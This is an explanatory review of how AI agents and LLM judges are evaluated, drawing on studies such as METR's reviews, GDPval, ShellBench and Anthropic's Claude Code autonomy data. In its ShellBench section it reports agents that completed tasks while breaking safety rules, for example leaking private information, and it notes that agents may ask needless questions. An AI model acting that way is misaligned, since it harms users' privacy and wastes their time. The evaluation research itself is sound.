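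Graders can also accept more than one grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how developers choose an LLM judge. Developers usually collect one rating per item from each of several people, combine each item's ratings into a single "correct" rating, and pick the judge that matches the correct ratings most often. But a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable still has to choose one.

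Suppose raters think 30 out of 100 pages could fairly count as either useful or not useful, and they tend to answer "no" when in doubt. A judge that answers "yes" in those cases loses up to 30 points of agreement without making a mistake. That penalty disappears if raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings. This figure comes from one dataset, so the loss on others could be quite different.

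### Who writes the rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For the sales page, a designer might give 3 points for figures that match the ledger, 2 for stating what counts as sales, and 1 for fitting on one page. Agent A meets all three criteria and scores 100%. Agent C doesn't define sales, so it scores 4/6, or 67%. If the designer then adds 3 points for explaining why profits fell, which only C does, A drops to 6/9 (67%) and C rises to 7/9 (78%). C now ranks above A, even though neither page has changed.

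Graders who share a rubric can agree without having settled what good work is. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared LLM judges that each wrote their own rubric with judges that shared a structure. The average correlation between judges' scores was about 0.24 with separate rubrics and reached about 0.62 with shared structure.

Rubrics work better where a profession already has shared standards. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which concerns health advice, a judge that gave one overall score based on general principles had an agreement of 0.291 with six experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Splitting the grade into yes-or-no criteria raised the agreement to 0.876.

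The most direct evidence on ranking comes from software. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent read each project and write a rubric for the task without seeing the accepted solution. A second model then used the rubrics to mark 7,291 solutions from fifteen systems without running any code. Within a task, a solution that passed the real tests outscored one that failed them about 83% of the time. When the systems were ranked only by the rubric scores of their failed solutions, the ranking almost perfectly matched the ranking by tests passed (a rank correlation of 0.968). This suggests that systems that solve more tasks also come closer to solving the ones they fail.

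These tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, so the requests were mostly clear and had a settled purpose. Solutions that resembled the accepted one tended to get higher scores, even though the rubrics were supposed to allow any correct approach. Gerek and colleagues warn that raw scores can be compared only between solutions graded with the same rubric, so a solution that scores 80% on one task isn't necessarily better than one that scores 70% on another.

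### LLM judges without an answer key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested what makes LLM judges agree. Six model configurations answered open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six graded all the answers. Lin then removed parts of the marking guide for twelve of the questions. The study defines reliability as the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers.

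| What the judges had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, the judges' marks also rose by 7.4% of full marks. With it, cheap judges gave nearly the same marks as the most expensive ones. Most of the judges' reliability therefore came from a reference answer, which an ill-defined task doesn't have. Lin used no human graders, so the study mainly measures whether the judges agree, not whether they are right. The only check on accuracy was that the judges gave almost full marks to the official answers and none to blank ones.

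Agreement with people also looks better in some statistics than in others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that people had already compared, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

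Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but chance probably can't explain all of it. An 85% agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 71%, which is far too high for labels split fairly evenly between the first answer, the second and a tie. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them. Judges may therefore be worst at recognising that two answers are equally good, a common situation when a task has many good answers.

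A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts, but when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such bias. Hardly any of the 21 models preferred longer answers, which is an old complaint about judges. But judges that do well on one kind of material don't reliably do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong.

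Random variation in a judge's verdicts matters most when answers are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority, and a dependable majority took 11 repeats. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found that judge noise was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but about as large as the gap between models next to each other in the ranking. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

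### What IBM's study found

Designers can avoid judges by scoring only what a program can check, but Zhou and Shbita of IBM show that such checks may cover little of what a task asks for. One task in IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, asks for a story told by a man, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The grader only counts the "i"s, so a reply consisting of almost any other single letter passes.

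Zhou and Shbita scored a program that ignores every request and outputs a fixed string such as "AAA". It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This gives a useful floor for the scale. High scores are still meaningful, since no fixed string could reach GPT-5's 95.9%, but they don't measure whether the stories are worth reading.

Zhou and Shbita also cite a finding that rewording can cut IFEval scores by up to 61.8%. That figure comes from *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and is a relative drop for one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. It compares how often the model succeeds on a single prompt with how often it succeeds on all ten prompts in a related group. Some of these prompts only reword the request, but others add an instruction or change the requirement, for instance from "at least 400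 words" to "around 450 words".

Requiring ten successes lowers a score even if the wording has no effect. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, as its score fell by 18.3% to about 78%. The 61.8% figure is therefore closer to a pass^k result than to a measure of how much rewording lowers scores. The choice of measure can also change a model's rank, as when one version of Google's Gemma rose from 17th place to 7th.

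ComplexBench uses an LLM judge for part of its grading. IBM found that the same judge's scores for identical outputs varied by up to 2% between runs, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models one point apart, but not to hide a large difference.

In the other case, a model reads a description of, say, a document upload and writes code for a diagram of the messages between the systems involved. Many diagrams could be right. Two LLM judges scored each diagram the model produced on several criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness, and the overall score was a plain average. When Zhou and Shbita added worked examples to the prompt, the logic score rose from 67.71 to 80.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.90 to 73.90 for Granite 3.3 8B, but the overall score fell.

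Every criterion had the same weight, so Llama's other scores must together have fallen by more than the 12.87 points it gained in logic. With the separate scores, a developer could keep the examples and work on whatever got worse, rather than drop the examples because the average fell. Zhou and Shbita suggest checking syntax with an ordinary program and using judges only for logic and meaning, which keeps judge noise out of the parts that have a definite answer. AM-Bench scores completion and compliance separately for a similar reason.

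### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR counted "not purely automatic scoring" among its messiness factors, and its *Research Update* (2025) tested what automatic scoring misses by comparing it with holistic grading of the same software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand and found that none could be merged as they stood.

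Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, two had other quality problems, and one was missing part of the main function. The reviewers estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took people. Grading each submission as a pass or a rejection doesn't show that an agent did useful work but left 26 minutes of repairs. The projects have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers weren't their maintainers.

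In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so experienced people evidently disagree about what is good enough even when the goal is clear.

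METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to failure to fix the reported problem.

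The rejection rate is for first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025. The agents got no feedback or second attempt, whereas human contributors usually get both. METR also found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR included only the best model at each point in time.

Acceptance also depends on more than the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones that had passed the same automatic checks. METR's blind review prevented this reluctance. However, *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied. Those changes only reorganised existing code, so the figure doesn't contradict METR's.

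### GDPval and comparison by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, uses blind comparison instead of a reference answer. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks ask for finished work such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour.

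Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. For each pair of experts, the researchers scored a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and calculated

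agreement = 1 − |first expert's score − second expert's score|

Two people choosing win or loss at random would reach 50% on this measure, and 56% if they also chose ties a third of the time. One expert's verdict is therefore weak evidence. In a separate check on comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, other experts preferred its work in about 23% of ratings.

Averages over many verdicts are much steadier. Three experts graded each of three attempts at every task, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The margin of error on a win rate is then somewhere between two and seven points, depending on how similar the verdicts on one task are. Nagl describes the same effect in a 1968 study of 17 law professors who graded the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had 0.96. The standard formula for averaging k graders, each with reliability r, is

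reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three such professors would already reach about 0.81.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but it was less accurate when grading the strongest OpenAI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Google model to grade GDPval work, and the model matched the experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. That sample is too small to tell whether it is a better grader than OpenAI's.

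The experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, which Patwardhan and colleagues list among the test's limitations. They therefore tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. The short prompts left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem, and details of the format. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

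This test resembles the deletion experiments, but an expert could still prefer a good result that took an unexpected approach. The people whose work was used for comparison presumably had the full request, so the drop may partly reflect the AI having less information than they did. A fairer test for ill-defined work would give two agents the same vague request and ask experts which result they would rather use.

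An average can still hide disagreement. If half the finance managers strongly prefer the regional table and half strongly prefer the page about freight costs, each page wins 50% of the time and the two look equally good, although no manager thinks they are. For an ill-defined request, the designer should report that split, because it may be more informative to the manager than the average.

### Which methods can support a ranking

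Blind comparison by experts is the best-supported way to rank systems on open-ended work, if each system attempts a few hundred tasks and several people grade each result. No one has to settle the right answer beforehand. But a win rate depends on the work a system was compared with, so it can't show whether the system's work is good enough to use. METR's maintainers judged that more directly, but there were only four of them and they accepted only 68% of code that had already been merged, so their judgments can't reliably separate two similar systems.

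Rubrics can also be used to rank systems if every system is graded against the same ones. The evidence for this is good when the task is code with a clear purpose, but much weaker for requests like the manager's, where another author could write an equally sensible rubric and get a different ranking. LLM judges can sort systems into tiers if the designer swaps the order of the answers, repeats close comparisons and checks a sample of the verdicts against several people's judgments. A lead of one or two points is very weak evidence that one system is better when there is no reference answer or agreed rubric.

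Separate scores, verdicts on individual rubric criteria and METR's categories of failure are best kept for diagnosis. A developer can use them to see that an agent writes working code without documentation, or that a new prompt improved logic but made another quality worse. Turning them into a ranking requires deciding how much each quality matters, which the manager who made the vague request hasn't done.

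## Evidence from deployed systems and realistic work

Experiments show that agents do worse when a request lacks a date or changes halfway, but the experimenters choose how many requests have these faults. In AM-Bench, six of the seven versions of every task are unclear. If only one real request in a thousand were unclear, such results would matter little to most users. Records of people using agents can help show how common unclear requests are and whether agents fail more often on them. Real requests come with no hidden reference stating what the user wanted, so researchers have to infer it.

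### Mismatched requests in production logs

Zhang and colleagues, who built Drift-Bench++, also analysed 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from a commercial agent platform. They call the platform ProdAgent, a pseudonym. Its agents work on long tasks using files, a browser and other tools, and send their results through users' messaging channels.

A request with the wrong date looks like any other request, so the researchers looked at what the user wrote afterwards. They kept only sessions with at least two user messages. They then used two language models from different families to judge whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request. Approvals, requested follow-up information and ordinary next steps didn't count.

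In 23.7% of the sessions where the two judges agreed, the user's request at some point differed from what they wanted. These discrepancies included all four families of communication faults and all four kinds of goal change in Drift-Bench++. Sessions with a discrepancy needed substantially more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without one.

The 23.7% leaves out sessions with only one user message, so it isn't the share of all requests that are unclear. If the platform had as many one-message sessions as longer ones, and no one-message session had a mismatch, the rate over all sessions would be about 12%. But some one-message sessions presumably do have a mismatch, because a user may give up or never notice that the agent used the wrong quarter. If "requested follow-up information" covers replies to the agent's questions, the count also leaves out the unclear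 requests that agents handled best.

The lower scores are consistent with the experimental results, but they show only a correlation. Difficult tasks probably lead to more corrections, more tool calls and worse results, even when the request is clear. Bad results can also cause corrections. A manager who receives a bad report may explain in more detail what she wanted, and the judges may mistake this for a repair of her request. Some of the extra tool calls simply carry out the change she asked for. Comparing matched sessions helps, but researchers can match sessions only on what the platform recorded, which may not include how well users knew what they wanted.

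Company policy prevents Zhang and colleagues from releasing the sessions, so outsiders can't check whether the judges mistook a new task for a corrected one, or whether the results were better when the agent had asked a question early on. Zhang and colleagues also don't disclose how the platform produced its records of users' intentions or its quality scores, which they call "human scores" in one place and "platform evaluation scores" in another.

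### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic has published figures on both for Claude Code, its coding agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. These were the most common reasons:

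| Why Claude stopped to involve the user | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
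| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests account for only 13% of Claude's stops, but stops to offer a choice between approaches can also clarify what the user wants. If an agent asks the furniture company's manager whether she wants sales by region or by product line, that question could fall into either category.

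People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. If the reasons are the same for everyone, an experienced user interrupts to supply context or a correction in

0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.029

or about 3% of turns, and to change the requirements in about 0.45%, which is one turn in 220. Goal revisions are almost certainly more common than that. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so a user who changes her mind can wait for Claude to finish and put the change in her next message, which isn't an interruption. Zhang and colleagues count such messages, and they count whole sessions instead of turns, so their much higher rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

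Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Elsewhere, Anthropic calls getting agents to pursue the goals users want "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development".

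The difference between these figures and the results of HiL-Dynamics, where Claude Code rarely asked and mostly failed, may partly reflect how missed gaps were detected. The HiL-Dynamics researchers planted the gaps, so they could count the ones Claude missed. In ordinary use, a silent assumption goes unrecorded unless somebody notices it. Claude also classified the conversations, so it may have overlooked the same vague requests twice, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations to check. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may ask more often.

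The study also gives some idea of how harmful wrong guesses are. In a separate sample of almost a million tool calls through Anthropic's public API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Agents in UnderSpecBench often changed the wrong object, but nobody confirmed their actions, so such accidents are probably rarer in actual use. However, more experienced users of Claude Code supervise its individual steps less closely. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

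### ShellBench and its cluttered folders

Logs of real use don't include an answer key. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 100 everyday tasks modelled on real use. The tasks are based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests, and a language model described a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then invented the files and wrote the tasks. The subjects therefore reflect what people ask for, but the developers made up the wording and the clutter.

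For the 90 tasks graded against a rubric, the median request has 43 words and the median workspace has 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available table is at the farther one. The request also requires the agent to name the files that settled the questions of budget and timing.

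The first results, in November 2026, covered 12 models in five harnesses and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of runs on average across the harnesses. A December revision extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 runs, and the best score was still 62.5%. The launch announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries and 48.8% all three times. Some of the variation between tries may come from the LLM judge, which graded each run only once.

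An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement in the rubric, and a typical rubric has 7 or 8. If the requirements were independent and the agent had a 94% chance of meeting each, it would pass about 63% of the time (0.94^7.5 ≈ 0.63). The best agents may therefore meet most of the requirements even on tasks they fail.

The restaurant task shows how much one requirement can matter. In the December results, 828 of 846 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been

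(220 + 518) / 846 ≈ 87%

instead of 26%. The agents had to name the files because the user asked for them, so the failures are fair. But nearly all the agents handled the conflicting records well enough to find the right restaurant. What they failed to do was follow an explicit instruction about how to report the result.

Agents on the benchmark seem to commonly leave out information they have already collected. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. That is about 44% of all failures. A clearer request or a chance to ask questions might not have prevented many of these.

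ShellBench is hard to use as evidence about unclear requests. An agent can fail because it never finds the right file among 188, because it can't tell which of two records applies, or because the task has many steps and a long list of requirements. Each task mixes these difficulties, and the published comparison has no version of the same task without them, so the 62.5% doesn't isolate the effect of any one. Reviewers also considered difficulty when deciding which tasks to keep, using trial runs by two of the models later tested.

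Designers could separate the causes by running the restaurant task in four versions, two with all the files and two with only the relevant ones. Within each pair, they would identify the current records in one request and leave the agent to work them out in the other. Comparing the large and small folders would show the effect of the irrelevant files, and comparing the two requests would show the effect of leaving the agent to resolve the conflict.

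More than half of the rubric requirements concern safety, such as not revealing private information in an email. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of runs in the November results failed at least one of these checks. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that were otherwise correct, or about 10%. A grader that checked only the result would have passed those 2,589 runs. Together, the figures imply that more than 20% of the runs that got the work wrong also failed a safety check. The developers planted phishing emails and other traps in some workspaces, so 15.7% isn't an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

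The ranking at the top is also uncertain. The three best models are within 1.1 percentage points of one another, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also the judge. Among the best five models, the choice of harness made about as much difference as the choice of model. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, but OpenClaw ranked only third on average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

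### Research tasks handed to OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on work that its own researchers chose to give them. It published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report under the same main title in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the November estimates of how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in:

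| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks come from real requesters, and the gains are large but vary a lot with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

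Comparing the 46% with ShellBench's 62.5% can't show whether research or everyday work is harder for agents, because the two were scored differently. A ShellBench run fails if it misses even one item on a prepared list. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or a failure, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

That exclusion could substantially change the reported success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can't determine the outcome of 20, and 37 of the other 80 succeed. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Ill-defined tasks are probably among the hardest to classify and the most likely to be excluded. If OpenAI used the same rule in November, its figures mostly cover tasks with a recognisable result.

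In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The November figures are stricter and count only tasks completed without help. But they treat a researcher who gives up on an agent the same as one who adds a forgotten detail, so they don't show how many of the other 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks fell short because the request was unclear.

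### What people choose to delegate

Users, rather than benchmark designers, choose the tasks in a usage log, and they learn what agents are good at. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 80% on monitoring tasks and 10% on serving-code tasks. In March, researchers give it 20 monitoring tasks and 80 serving-code tasks, and it completes 24 of the 100 (16 + 8). By October, they have learned to give it 50 of each, and it completes 45 (40 + 5). Its overall success rate has nearly doubled only because the mix of tasks changed.

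This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since newer models have also improved on benchmarks with fixed tasks. The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work than before, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person partly corrects for this, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly anyone can state them.

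People's choices also affect how many unclear requests appear in the data. A manager who has twice received the wrong sales total may start defining "sales" in every request, or go back to writing the report herself. Either way, the logs would contain fewer unclear requests, although her work is no clearer than before.

Much of the least defined work may never reach an agent. In September, OpenAI wrote that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced, and that people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In Simon's terms, researchers were giving structure to the problem before they delegated it. This is consistent with the November interviews, in which researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

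Anthropic's figures on its own research suggest that agents are starting to get broader requests. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. However, Claude produced some of the ratings behind these figures, and a broad prompt can still have a clear goal, such as making a program faster.

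A researcher can remove the bias by giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can improve the result by choosing an easier one. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But METR had to choose a task with a clear goal that a program can measure, so the study leaves out most of what makes real requests unclear.

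A company could test the effect of clarifying questions on users' own requests. After a user delegates a task, it would randomly assign whether the agent must first look for gaps in the request and ask about them. Both groups would have the same mix of clear, vague and difficult requests on average, so a consistent difference in later corrections or quality scores would come from the extra check. The company behind ProdAgent already records both corrections and quality scores. The experiment would cover only tasks that users were willing to delegate.
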